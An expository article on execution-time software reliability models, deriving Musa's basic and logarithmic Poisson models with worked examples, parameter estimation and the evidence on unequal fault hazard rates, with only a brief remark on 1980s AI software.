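# Execution-time reliability models for software and their application to AI systems

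## What software reliability measures

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers estimate it with statistical models, most of which treat failures as random events and use failures found in testing to forecast how often the program will fail in use. Execution-time models are statistical models of this kind that count only the processor time a program has spent running, not the hours it sat idle. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, introduced the idea in 1975, and his basic execution time model is the best known of the kind. Early users built telephone exchanges, naval command systems and spacecraft, and needed a better basis than instinct for deciding when to stop testing.

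### Failures and faults

A failure occurs when a program's outward behaviour departs from what its users require. A fault, or bug, is the defect in the program that causes a failure under certain conditions. Rushby (1988) defined both terms this way in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA. Under his definition, a program that answers correctly but too slowly, or that its users find unworkable, has also failed.

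The difference matters because a fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described such a fault in the binary search routine he had written for Java's standard library. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. His code computed the middle position as (low + high) / 2, which looks correct. But the integer type he used cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. If low and high add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program crashes when it tries to read a negative position in the list. This happens only when the list holds roughly a billion elements or more and the search moves towards its upper end. Nobody reported such a crash for about nine years. The same flaw sat for two decades in a textbook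 version whose author, Jon Bentley, had tested it and proved it correct.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until it causes an error, a wrong internal state that may then cause a failure users can see. Bloch's fault was dormant even though practically every search ran the faulty line, because the line gave the right answer on small lists. The code did not change, but Bloch pointed out that billion-element lists, inconceivable in the 1980s, were common at Google by 2006.

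### How a fixed program can have a failure rate

Software reliability models assign a program a probability of failure, even though programs do not wear out as light bulb filaments do, and a conventional program with the same input and starting state gives the same output every time. Norman Schneidewind, who began working on software reliability for the US Navy in 1971, constantly met objections to this. In an interview in Cusick (2019), *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, he recalled engineers who told him that software reliability could not exist because software does not wear out, and contractors who told him "our software does not fail". He granted that someone who knew everything about a program and its inputs would not need probability. But nobody does, and most programs have so many possible inputs that he thought it reasonable to treat failures as random.

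*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) divides a program's operation into runs. Each run takes one set of inputs, produces one set of outputs and uses some processor time. Nobody can predict exactly which input will come next, but some kinds of input are more common than others. The program's operational profile lists these kinds with their relative frequencies. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) adds that every fault has a "fail set", the inputs that make it cause a failure. How often a fault causes failures depends on how many inputs are in its fail set and how often users supply them.

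A program's fail set and operational profile together determine its failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a program performs 1,000 binary searches per hour of running, and that one search in ten million falls in the fail set of Bloch's fault. The expected number of failures per hour is then 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 hours. A second user, whose lists never exceed a million elements, runs the same code with a failure rate of zero. All the randomness comes from the arrival of the inputs. A reliability figure therefore describes a program together with a way of using it, and is incomplete without the operational profile.

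### Reliability, hazard rate and failure intensity

Reliability, R(τ), is the probability that a program runs from time 0 to execution time τ without failing. The hazard rate, z(τ), is the rate of failure at time τ, given that no failure has yet occurred. If a program has run without failure until τ, the probability that it fails during the next very short interval of execution time, δ, is z(τ) × δ.

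To survive until τ + δ, the program has to survive until τ and then get through the extra stretch as well:

R(τ + δ) = R(τ) × (1 − z(τ)δ)

Subtracting R(τ) from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ shrink towards zero gives a differential equation:

dR/dτ = −z(τ) R(τ)

If neither the program nor its operational profile changes, there is no reason for the hazard rate to drift, so let it be a constant λ. The program has certainly not failed before it starts, so R(0) = 1, and the solution is

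R(τ) = exp(−λτ)

Rushby's example was a text editor with a reliability over eight hours of 0.97 when used by a secretary and 0.83 when used by a hacker. If those are eight hours of execution at a constant failure rate λ, the secretary's λ is −ln(0.97)/8, about 0.0038 failures per hour, or one failure every 263 hours. The hacker's is −ln(0.83)/8, about 0.023 per hour, or one every 43 hours. The same program therefore has a failure rate about six times higher for the hacker. Over forty hours the gap in reliability widens, with 0.86 for the secretary and 0.39 for the hacker.

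With a constant failure rate λ, the mean time to failure is 1/λ, but the probability of running that long without failing is exp(−1), or only about 37%. High reliability over long periods therefore requires a very low failure rate. For example, Musa and Ackerman's sample target of a 0.995 probability of 1,000 failure-free processor hours requires a rate of about one failure in 200,000 hours.

Reliability and hazard rate both concern the next failure. Testing produces many failures, so engineers describe them with failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of execution time. If μ(τ) is the expected number of failures by time τ, the failure intensity λ(τ) is its slope, dμ/dτ. The letter λ denotes both hazard rate and failure intensity because, under the assumptions of most of the models, the current hazard rate equals the current failure intensity.

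Those assumptions define a Poisson process, a model of random events in which counts in separate intervals are independent. Rushby listed four of them. The count starts at zero. What happens in the next interval does not depend on the history of earlier failures. The chance of one failure in a short stretch δ is λ(τ)δ. The chance of two or more in the same short stretch is negligible. From these it follows that the probability of exactly m failures by time τ is

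P(m) = μᵐ exp(−μ) / m!

where μ is the expected number by that time. Setting m to zero and μ to λτ recovers the reliability formula. For Rushby's hacker over forty hours, μ is 0.93, so the chances are about 39% of no failure, 37% of exactly one and 24% of two or more.

Musa and Ackerman compared software failures to the calls that reach a switchboard or the taxis that break down in a city each day, both standard examples of Poisson processes. The comparison has some support from a 1979 study by Musa, cited by Lyu, which found no significant correlation between failures in data from 15 projects. The process is homogeneous when the failure rate stays the same, as with a finished program that nobody is modifying. When programmers fix faults as they find them, the rate falls during testing and the process is nonhomogeneous.

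### Why execution time

All of this requires a time axis, and until 1975 everyone in the field used calendar time, with messy results. Lyu recounted that Martin Shooman, one of the first modellers, had to add a curve for how the project's staffing changed over time, and the best curve depended on the project. Schneidewind recommended trying several reliability functions on each project and keeping whichever fitted.

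Musa suspected that calendar time was the wrong basis for measuring software reliability. As he and Ackerman later wrote, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." Suppose a program runs for five processor hours in its first week of testing and fails five times. In the second week the testers get more machine time, and the program runs for fifty hours and fails ten times. The doubling in failures per week suggests that the program is getting worse, but its failure rate in execution time has fallen from one an hour to one every five hours.

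*A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) made its estimates in execution time, then converted them to calendar time so that managers could put a date on the result. Given a target mean time to failure, the method estimated how much execution time testing would need and revised the estimate as failures occurred. A few years later, Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* reported tests of the approach on more than 20 software systems. Lyu judged the evidence favoring execution time over calendar time "substantial", citing three works, only one of which was by Musa, with a co-author.

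Failure intensity measured in execution time depends on the speed of the processor. If the program with the binary search moves to a machine twice as fast, it performs 2,000 searches per hour of execution instead of 1,000, and its failure intensity doubles even though the code and the mix of inputs are unchanged. A figure in failures per processor hour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which processor was used.

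Musa and Ackerman claimed that execution time accurately reflects the stress on a program, given a random selection of inputs from the operational profile. A program that spends an hour repeating one easy input accumulates an hour of execution time but is hardly tested. Execution time is a convenient way to count inputs drawn from the profile, and it works as long as the inputs arrive at a steady rate and their mix stays the same.

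Engineers could also count the draws directly. Musa's later course material, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, allowed failure intensity to be expressed per "natural" unit, such as a telephone call, a transaction or a page of output. A general term for such a unit is a demand, meaning one request or task put to the system. A more radical alternative drops time and defines reliability as the proportion of possible inputs that the program handles correctly. Musa found this theoretically appealing but impractical, because any useful program has too many possible inputs to enumerate, and the counts would need weighting by frequency and running time before engineers could combine them with hardware figures. Lyu set the idea aside for similar reasons. These were practical judgements about conventional software, and they left open whether time or inputs better explains why a program fails.

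### The models of the 1970s

Cusick traced the first software reliability model to a 1967 internal memo by G. R. Hudson at the System Development Corporation, which few people saw. The first published models came in the early 1970s from Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda, who were working on the Navy's tactical data system, and independently from Shooman. Jelinski and Moranda assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, that each fault contributes the same amount to the failure rate, and that programmers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure. If 30 faults each contribute 0.02 failures an hour, the rate starts at 0.6 failures an hour and falls by 0.02 with each repair.

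Musa kept the core of the Jelinski–Moranda model but measured time by program execution. In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto replaced the model's stepwise decline in failure rate with a smooth exponential curve and described the failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Lyu considered the Goel–Okumoto model and its close relatives, including Musa's, practically indistinguishable from the Jelinski–Moranda original. So by the end of the 1970s, other models shared the mathematics of Musa's basic execution time model. The advantages of Musa's model were its use of execution time and its two parameters, the initial failure intensity and the total number of expected failures, which an engineer could estimate before testing from information such as program size.

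In 1988 Rushby called the basic execution time model the most accurate and most generally recommended model available, with a record over many large projects. Those projects were all conventional software. NASA had asked him about AI software, which then meant programs that used rules of thumb and search to do work that people had thought needed human judgement. He noted that conditions that interfere with reliability models, such as doubt about what counts as a failure, were common in AI development. He also found no systematic failure data for any AI program, and without it he thought it "rash" to guess whether this model, or any other built for conventional software, could predict how often an AI system would fail.

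## The basic execution time model, derived and worked

If we treat failures as a Poisson process, we can calculate the probability of any number of failures by time τ from μ(τ), the expected number by that time. The basic execution time model gives a formula for μ(τ) for the period when testers are running a program and programmers are repairing it. Rushby derived the formula from assumptions about the faults in the program.

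### From faults to failures

The derivation starts from four assumptions:

1. The number of faults at the start of testing is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean ω₀.
2. Every fault has the same hazard rate.
3. That rate, φ, stays constant while the fault remains in the program.
4. When a fault causes a failure, programmers find and remove it immediately.

Take a single fault first. As for a whole program with a constant hazard rate, the probability that it has caused no failure by time τ is exp(−φτ), so the probability that it has caused one is

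F(τ) = 1 − exp(−φτ)

It cannot cause a second, because programmers have removed it. The expected number of failures by time τ is therefore the expected number of faults multiplied by the probability that each has shown itself:

μ(τ) = ω₀(1 − exp(−φτ))

The failure intensity is the slope of this curve:

λ(τ) = ω₀φ exp(−φτ)

At the start of testing the exponential equals 1, so the initial failure intensity, λ₀, is ω₀φ. In other words, it is the number of faults times the rate at which each one causes failures. Nobody can observe the hazard rate of a single hidden fault, but testers can observe how often the whole program fails, so it helps to replace φ with λ₀/ω₀:

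μ(τ) = ω₀(1 − exp(−λ₀τ/ω₀))

λ(τ) = λ₀ exp(−λ₀τ/ω₀)

Rearranging the first of these gives exp(−λ₀τ/ω₀) = 1 − μ/ω₀. Putting that into the second removes time altogether:

λ(μ) = λ₀(1 − μ/ω₀)

The failure intensity falls linearly with the number of failures, from λ₀ at the start to zero after ω₀ failures. The program's failure intensity is the sum of the hazard rates of its remaining faults, and every fault has the same hazard rate φ, so each repair lowers the intensity by φ. If some faults caused failures far more often than others, testers would tend to encounter those first, and the curve would start steep and then flatten.

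The first assumption treats the number of faults as a Poisson random variable, although any actual program contains a definite number. The Jelinski–Moranda model uses a fixed number, and *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) shows that it gives the same formulas. But with a fixed number, the failure counts in separate intervals are not independent. If a program has exactly 30 faults and testers find 20 in the first hour, they can find at most 10 in the second. With a Poisson number of faults, a high count in the first hour still leaves fewer faults to find, but it is also evidence that the program had more than ω₀ faults to begin with. These two effects cancel exactly, so the failures form a Poisson process.

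Strictly, μ in the straight-line formula is the expected number of failures, but engineers use the number that testers have counted. The difference is small when the model fits and the numbers are large.

### Imperfect repair

Rushby called the assumption of immediate removal "clearly unrealistic". Programmers sometimes fail to locate a fault, and sometimes introduce a new one while repairing an old one. The model accounts for this with the fault reduction factor, B, the average number of faults that programmers remove per failure. B falls when programmers miss faults or make bad repairs, and rises when they find faults by reading the code before those faults cause failures. In the experiments he cited, B ranged from 0.925 to 0.993 and averaged 0.955.

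After μ failures, programmers have removed Bμ faults on average, which leaves ω₀ − Bμ. Each of these still has hazard rate φ, so

λ = φ(ω₀ − Bμ)

The intensity reaches zero when μ equals ω₀/B. This number, ν₀, is the total number of failures that the program would ever produce if testing and repair went on for ever. It exceeds the number of faults because each fault leads to 1/B failures on average. Since φω₀ is still λ₀, the equation becomes λ = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀). And since λ is the slope of μ, this is a differential equation. Solving it from μ = 0 gives the model in its usual form:

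μ(τ) = ν₀(1 − exp(−λ₀τ/ν₀))

λ(τ) = λ₀ exp(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

λ(μ) = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀)

These are the earlier formulas with ν₀ in place of ω₀. An engineer who knows the two parameters, λ₀ and ν₀, can calculate everything else. Musa and Ackerman pointed out that repairs need not be immediate either, provided that testers do not count repeated failures from a fault they have already recorded.

### A worked example

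Rushby's example is a program with 90 faults, a fault reduction factor of 0.9 and an initial failure intensity of 10 failures per hour of processor time. The expected total number of failures is ν₀ = 90/0.9 = 100. Each failure therefore lowers the intensity by λ₀/ν₀ = 10/100, or 0.1 failures per hour.

After 50 failures the intensity is 10 × (1 − 50/100) = 5 failures per hour. After 10 hours of execution it is 10 × exp(−1) = 3.68 failures per hour, and the expected number of failures by then is 100 × (1 − exp(−1)), or about 63. The same formulas give the rest of the curve:

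| Processor hours of testing | Expected failures so far | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 3.68 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 99.3 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 99.995 | 0.000454 |

A manager usually wants to know how much more testing a program needs before its failure intensity falls from a present value, λ₁, to a target, λ₂. The straight-line formula, solved for μ, gives μ = ν₀(1 − λ/λ₀). Subtracting its value at λ₁ from its value at λ₂ gives the number of further failures:

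Δμ = (ν₀/λ₀)(λ₁ − λ₂)

The formula for λ(τ), solved for τ, gives τ = (ν₀/λ₀) ln(λ₀/λ). The same subtraction gives the further execution time:

Δτ = (ν₀/λ₀) ln(λ₁/λ₂)

Rushby set a target of 0.000454 failures per hour, or one failure in about 2,200 hours. *Software Analysis Handbook*, a NASA guide (Lee, Gunn and colleagues, 1994), gives the usual objective for flight software as anything up to 10 failures per thousand processor hours, so Rushby's target of 0.454 per thousand is strict. To reach it from 3.68 failures per hour, the program must fail (100/10) × (3.68 − 0.000454), or about 37, more times, which takes (100/10) × ln(3.68/0.000454), or about 90, hours.

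The expected number of failures between two intensities depends on their difference, but the time depends on their ratio, so halving the intensity always takes 6.9 hours in this example. Testers can expect 50 failures while the intensity falls from 10 to 5 failures per hour, but only 0.005 while it falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. Between hour 50 and hour 100, the predicted intensity falls by a factor of almost 150, yet the expected number of failures is only 0.67. Testers would see almost no failures during the second half of the work, so the manager would be relying on the failures from the first half and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

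### Predicting the parameters before testing

Musa used "prediction" for calculations from facts about the program, such as its size, and "estimation" for calculations from recorded failures. A manager who has to book testers and machine time before the first test has to use prediction, because there is no failure data yet.

Rushby predicted ν₀ from the program's length, which he considered the simplest predictor of the number of faults and one of the best. Across many projects, the average is about 99.5 faults per thousand lines of source code during coding. The average falls to 19.7 at unit test, when programmers test the parts separately, and to 6.01 at system test, when testers run the whole program. A 20,000-line program entering system test should therefore contain about 120 faults. Dividing by the average B of 0.955 gives ν₀ = 126 failures.

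Projects vary widely around these averages. Malaiya, in *Software Reliability*, proposed multiplying a base fault density by factors for the people and the process. His factor for the programming team runs from 0.4 for a highly skilled team to 2.5 for a weak one, so team skill alone could give one program about six times as many faults as another of the same length. The factor for the maturity of the development process runs from 0.05 to 1.5. He called the factors preliminary and advised organizations to adjust them with data from their own similar projects.

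Predicting λ₀ also requires the rate at which each fault causes failures, which Pai wrote as φ = fK. The linear execution frequency, f, is the number of times per second the processor could run through the program if it executed every instruction once, in order. The fault exposure ratio, K, is the average number of failures each remaining fault causes per such pass.

In Rushby's example, the compiler turns each of the 20,000 source lines into four machine instructions, for a total of 80,000. A processor that executes 3 million instructions per second could run through all of them 37.5 times per second, which is the value of f. The average measured value of K is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure per fault in about 2.4 million passes. Multiplying f by K and by 3,600 seconds gives φ = 0.057 failures per hour for each fault, so 120 faults give λ₀ = 6.8 failures per hour. Reducing the intensity to 0.1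 failures per hour would then take (126/6.8) × ln(6.8/0.1), or 78 hours of processor time.

K is so small because a processor can execute a faulty line many times without a failure, as happened with Bloch's binary search. K is the hardest number to obtain. Measurements on several large systems ranged from 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 10.6 × 10⁻⁷, and with the ends of that range the same calculation gives about 172 and 38 hours instead of 78. So even if the fault count were exactly right, a manager would know the testing time only to within a factor of four or five.

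Data from past projects can be used to estimate the rate λ₀/ν₀ without knowing K. If a program is twice as long and has the same density of faults, it has twice as many faults, but the processor runs through it half as often. The initial failure intensity stays the same and the testing time doubles. Malaiya noted that, in the same environment, λ₀/ν₀ multiplied by the program's length should be constant. If the rate was 0.002 per second for a 5,000-line program, it should be about a third of that for a 15,000-line program.

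The formula's dependence on processor speed causes more trouble. In another of Malaiya's examples, a program of 10,000 lines starts with 25 faults per thousand lines and runs on a processor that executes 70 million instructions per second. The formula gives 2,056 seconds, about 34 minutes, as the time needed to remove nine-tenths of the faults. For a processor that executes 3 billion instructions per second, it gives 48 seconds, which could be right only if testers also supplied new inputs 43 times as fast. Malaiya cautioned that K may depend on the testing strategy and on the initial number of faults.

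### Estimating the parameters from failures

Once testing has produced enough failures, engineers can estimate λ₀ and ν₀ from the recorded failure times. They usually do this by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes those times most probable.

Suppose testers record m failures, at execution times τ₁ to τₘ, and stop at time T. Under a Poisson process, the chance of a failure in a short stretch δ at time τ₁ is λ(τ₁)δ, and likewise for each of the others. The chance of no failures in the rest of the period is exp(−μ(T)). The likelihood of the whole record is therefore proportional to

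λ(τ₁) × λ(τ₂) × … × λ(τₘ) × exp(−μ(T))

The formulas for λ(τ) and μ(τ) turn this into an expression in λ₀ and ν₀. Its maximum lies where its slope with respect to each parameter is zero. Writing b for λ₀/ν₀, this gives two conditions:

ν₀(1 − exp(−bT)) = m

average failure time = 1/b − T/(exp(bT) − 1)

The first condition makes the fitted curve pass through the observed number of failures at the end of the test. The second determines b from the average failure time. If most failures came early, the average is low and b is large, so the program is improving quickly and few failures remain. If failures came at a steady rate, the average is T/2 and b is zero, so there is no sign of improvement and the model gives no finite estimate of how many failures remain.

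Early in testing, a few failures can change the average a lot, so the estimates are unstable. Malaiya advised engineers not to use them until they have stabilized, and Pai gave a similar warning about using maximum likelihood with few data. Musa and Ackerman suggested applying the method only to reasonably large components, for instance 5,000 lines with five faults per thousand lines, or 25 faults in total.

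A sample printout in the handbook by Lee and colleagues shows how uncertain these estimates can be. The printout is from the SRE Toolkit, a program written at Bell Laboratories, and uses data on 15 failures in 21 hours of execution. The best estimate of the present failure intensity is 10.5 failures per thousand hours, well below the objective of 20. But the 95% confidence limits are 0.66 and 127, a range of almost 200 to 1. The software may have easily met its objective, or it may be failing about six times as often as the objective allows.

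### Ninety-eight failures in eleven hours

Musa and Ackerman worked through a larger case in 1989, with 98 failures in 11.03 hours of execution time spread over 73 days of system testing. The first failures came seconds or minutes apart, and by the end the gaps had grown to 20 or 30 minutes. Fitting the basic model by maximum likelihood gave these results:

| Quantity | Lower 95% limit | Most likely | Upper 95% limit |
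|---|---|---|---|
| Total failures, ν₀ | 101 | 105 | 115 |
| Initial intensity, λ₀ (failures per hour) | 9.88 | 12.97 | 16.19 |
| Present intensity (failures per hour) | 0.470 | 0.847 | 1.467 |
| Further failures before the target | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Further execution time (hours) | 1.97 | 4.93 | 10.2 |
| Further calendar time (days) | 0.93 | 3.28 | 9.53 |

The table gives the failure intensities expected in operation. Testers had chosen their cases to avoid repetition, so the program failed twice as often per hour in test as it would in use. The formulas use the rates in test, so λ₀ is 25.93 failures per hour, twice the printed 12.97. The expected number of failures by 11.03 hours is then 105 × (1 − exp(−25.93 × 11.03/105)), or 98, as the first maximum-likelihood condition requires. Using 12.97 would give only 78. The present intensity in test is 1.70 failures per hour, and half of that matches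 the printed 0.847 to within rounding.

With 98 failures, the limits are far tighter than in the NASA sample. Even so, the upper limit for the present intensity is three times the lower one, while the limits for the total number of failures differ by only 14%. The present intensity depends on the number of failures still to come, which changes greatly with a small change in the total. A total of 105 leaves 7 failures, a total of 101 leaves 3, and a total of 115 leaves 17.

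The forecasts of further testing need more care, because the article is inconsistent about the target. Its table of inputs gives 0.01 failures per hour and its text 0.05. Neither produces the printed forecasts of 5 further failures and 4.93 further hours. A target of 0.25 failures per hour in operation, or 0.5 in test, produces both:

Δμ = (105/12.97) × (0.847 − 0.25) = 4.8

Δτ = (105/25.93) × ln(0.847/0.25) = 4.94 hours

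The time formula uses 25.93 because the remaining hours are hours of testing. With the 0.05 in the text, the program would need six or seven further failures and about 11.5 hours, more than twice the printed time. The article cannot be right that the program was 95% certain to reach 0.05 within 10.2 hours, because even the most likely time is longer.

The forecast of 3.28 days for another 4.93 hours of execution implies a much faster pace than the earlier 11 hours in 73 days because of how Musa's method converts execution time into calendar time. Lee and colleagues explained that the conversion depends on which resource limits progress at each stage: the people who identify failures, the people who correct faults, or computer time. The team had handled 98 failures in 73 days, or 1.3 a day, and the forecast of 5 in 3.28 days works out to 1.5 a day. The pace therefore probably depended on how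 quickly people could handle failures, and as failures became rarer, the team could run the software for more hours each day.

The article does not report what happened next, but Malaiya's table of hourly failures for T1, one of Musa's systems, probably does. Testers found 97 failures in T1's first 11 hours, and in the 1989 case the 98th came at 11.03 hours, so the two records almost certainly describe the same test. T1 had seven failures in the twelfth hour, six of them after the 98th. The fitted model predicted about 1.5 for the rest of that hour, and if that prediction were right, the chance of six or more would be below 1%. Malaiya noted that failures often jump when testers switch to a new strategy, because it uncovers a different class of faults. That may have happened here.

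Refitting the model by maximum likelihood to all 104 failures raises the estimated total from 105 to about 114. Malaiya fitted the model to the hourly failure rates and got a total of 101.5, fewer than the failures testers had already seen. He warned that early estimates of the total tend to be too low, and treated his forecast of when testing could stop as a lower limit.

The final count was probably higher still. *Software failure data*, the documentation for a published collection of Musa's records, lists 136 failures during system test and operation for the first system in the collection, a program of 21,700 instructions. If this is T1, as seems likely, the total exceeded the forecast of 105 and its upper 95% limit of 115. Part of the excess may have come from users supplying inputs that the testers had not. The confidence limits also allow only for chance variation in a program that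 fits the model, so they would be too narrow if the faults had unequal hazard rates. The testers would then have met the faults with the highest rates first, and the fitted curve would have levelled off too soon.

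## What the model assumes about failure rates

The basic model assumes that every fault has the same hazard rate, so each repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. It also assumes that the program contains a finite number of faults, that failures occur independently, that repairs remove faults at a steady average rate, and that nobody changes the program in other ways. Real projects rarely meet all of these conditions, so a manager needs to know how much error each violation adds to a forecast. The assumption of equal hazard rates deserves the most attention because the evidence against it is strong and it can cause very large errors.

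### How much faults differ

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on how often individual faults in the company's software caused failures. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, reported that the rates varied enormously in every major IBM product. In stable released products, some faults caused a failure every 18 months and others less than once in 5,000 years, a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1. More than half of the faults had a mean time to failure of over 1,500 years. Programmers could therefore remove over 60% of the faults and lower the failure rate by less than 3%. If all faults had caused failures equally often, removing 60% of them would have lowered the rate by 60%.

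Customers were already using these products, so testers had presumably caught the faults that caused failures every few minutes or hours. The spread is probably wider in a program just entering system test.

When faults differ, the average hazard rate of the remaining ones falls as testing goes on, even though the rate of each fault is constant. Suppose half of a program's faults each cause one failure per hour and the other half cause one per 100 hours. The average hazard rate at the start is 0.505 per hour. After five hours of testing and repair, only 0.7% of the frequent faults are left, against 95% of the rare ones, and the average has dropped to 0.017. In general, if the faults have hazard rates φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the average among those still undiscovered at time τ is

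h(τ) = Σ φᵢ exp(−φᵢτ) / Σ exp(−φᵢτ)

Differentiating this shows that the slope of h is minus the variance of the hazard rates among the surviving faults. The variance is positive unless all the rates are the same, so any difference between them makes the average fall.

The basic model's forecasts can be badly wrong when some faults cause failures much more often than others. For example, a program might have 100 faults, perfect repair and an initial intensity of 10 failures per hour, with ten of the faults causing 0.91 failures per hour each and the other ninety causing 0.01 each. After ten hours, testers can expect to have found all ten frequent faults and eight or nine of the rare ones. An engineer who fits the basic model to a typical record of those ten hours will estimate that the program will produce about 20 failures in total, and that four more hours of testing will bring the intensity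 down to 0.1 per hour. In fact, 81 faults remain, and reaching 0.1 takes another 210 hours.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) attributed a "law of diminishing returns" that they had consistently observed in their own work to the same mechanism. Once testers have removed the frequent faults, the rest are harder to find, and removing each one brings a smaller improvement. In their example, a command and control system, total execution time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

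The system is almost certainly T1, the program for which Musa and Ackerman had forecast a total of 105 failures. They put the 98th failure at 11.03 hours, or about 39,700 seconds. If Littlewood and Strigini's times are in seconds, that falls between their times for the 90th failure (29,361) and the 100th (42,015). In that case, the 130th failure came after 20.7 hours of testing. Nearly all of the system's 136 recorded failures therefore happened before users had it, so unfamiliar inputs from users cannot explain why the forecast was too low, though unequal hazard rates can.

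### The logarithmic model

Musa and Okumoto published a second model in 1984, the logarithmic Poisson execution time model, which drops the assumption of equal hazard rates. Musa and Ackerman described its starting point as the converse of the basic model's: some faults are more likely to cause failures than others, so the improvement from each correction declines exponentially as corrections accumulate. In symbols,

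λ(μ) = λ₀ exp(−θμ)

The parameter θ sets how quickly the intensity falls. In the basic model each failure lowers the intensity by a fixed amount, and in the logarithmic model it lowers it by a fixed percentage. Since λ is the slope of μ, this is again a differential equation. Moving the exponential to the other side gives exp(θμ) dμ = λ₀ dτ, and integrating from zero gives

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θτ + 1)

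λ(τ) = λ₀ / (λ₀θτ + 1)

The expected number of failures now grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Once λ₀θτ is much larger than 1, the failure intensity is close to 1/(θτ), so halving it requires about doubling the total execution time, whereas in the basic model each halving takes the same amount of additional execution time.

The two models can agree closely at first and then diverge widely. If both start at 10 failures per hour and the basic model has ν₀ = 100, both reach 5 failures per hour after 50 failures when exp(−50θ) = 0.5. This gives θ = 0.0139, so each failure lowers the other model's intensity by about 1.4%.

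| Target (failures per hour) | Basic: hours of testing | Basic: failures | Logarithmic: hours of testing | Logarithmic: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 | 50 | 7.2 | 50 |
| 1 | 23 | 90 | 65 | 166 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 99 | 714 | 332 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 99.9 | 7,206 | 498 |

After seven hours and 50 failures, a manager would have almost no basis for choosing between the two models. Yet one predicts that it takes 46 hours to reach 0.1 failures per hour, and the other predicts 714. For 0.01 failures per hour, the predicted times differ by a factor of about a hundred.

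Littlewood and Strigini's failure times allow a rough test on real data. The testers had found 130 failures by 74,364 seconds. A basic-model curve through the 40th and 90th failures levels off at 99, which is also its prediction for that time. A logarithmic curve through the same two points predicts 127. Using the 50th and 100th failures instead gives 107 for the basic model and 123 for the logarithmic one. Both models predicted too few failures, but the basic model's error was much larger. This test covers only one program, and fitting a curve through two points is crude.

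Mills and colleagues used a formula of the same shape in Cleanroom, IBM's method of developing software under statistical quality control. They wrote the mean time to failure after c software changes as MRᶜ, where M is the initial mean time to failure and R is the average factor by which each change improves it. If every failure leads to one change, this is the logarithmic model with R = exp(θ). They treated the formula as an agreed basis on which a developer could certify reliability to a customer, and did not claim that it was the true law of how programs improve.

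### How many faults there are

The basic and logarithmic models are the two ends of a range. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, described the spread of hazard rates with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a scale β and a shape α. For a program that starts with N faults, this gives

λ(τ) = Nαβ / (1 + βτ)^(α+1)

If α is very large, the hazard rates cluster around a single value and the formula becomes the basic model's. If α is close to zero, the rates spread out so widely that as many faults have rates between 0.001 and 0.01 failures per hour as between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula then becomes the logarithmic model's, with Nα in place of 1/θ. Choosing between the two models therefore means judging how much the faults' hazard rates differ, and Adams's data are more consistent with a wide spread.

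Taken literally, the logarithmic model assumes infinitely many faults, which no program has at any one time. The basic model is more realistic because it assumes a finite number, which makes ν₀ finite too. But that number is hard to estimate from failures, because early failures come mostly from the frequent faults and reveal little about how many rare ones there are. In the example with ninety rare faults, the engineer's estimate of 20 failures in total was too low by a factor of five.

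Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to use the number of faults without knowing their hazard rates. A fault with hazard rate φ is still in the program at time τ with probability exp(−φτ), so it contributes φ exp(−φτ) to the expected failure intensity. A very frequent fault contributes little because testers have probably found it, and a very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when φ = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), with e = 2.718. For N faults, then,

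λ(τ) ≤ N/(eτ)

After 100 hours of testing, a program that started with 100 faults has an expected intensity of at most 0.37 failures per hour. The program with ninety rare faults comes close to this limit, at 0.33. The basic model with λ₀ = 10 and ν₀ = 100 gives 0.00045. The bound also shows where the logarithmic model is too pessimistic. With perfect repair, a program with 100 faults needs at most 368 hours to reach 0.1 failures per hour, whatever their hazard rates, but the logarithmic model gives 714 hours because it allows 332 failures before that point.

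Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against an experiment in which researchers ran three programs side by side and corrected the faults they found. With N set to 31, the number of distinct faults in the programs, most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound required. But they took N from the completed experiment. Engineers on a live project have to estimate it independently, for instance from the number of lines of code, and any error in N causes a proportional error in the bound.

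### Whether failures are independent

If failures are independent, engineers can add the hazard rates of the remaining faults to get the program's failure intensity, and multiply the probabilities of separate failures to get the likelihood. The sum is wrong if one fault hides another. For example, if a program crashes whenever a user opens a certain menu, testers never reach the faults behind that menu. Repairing the crash exposes them, so the failure intensity rises when the model predicts a fall. If failures come in bursts for some other reason, the forecast may be right on average, but the confidence limits will be too narrow because the counts vary more than a Poisson process allows.

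The best evidence that failures are independent is still Musa's 1979 study of 15 projects. The study does not support the assumption that faults have equal hazard rates, because faults with very different rates can also produce uncorrelated failures.

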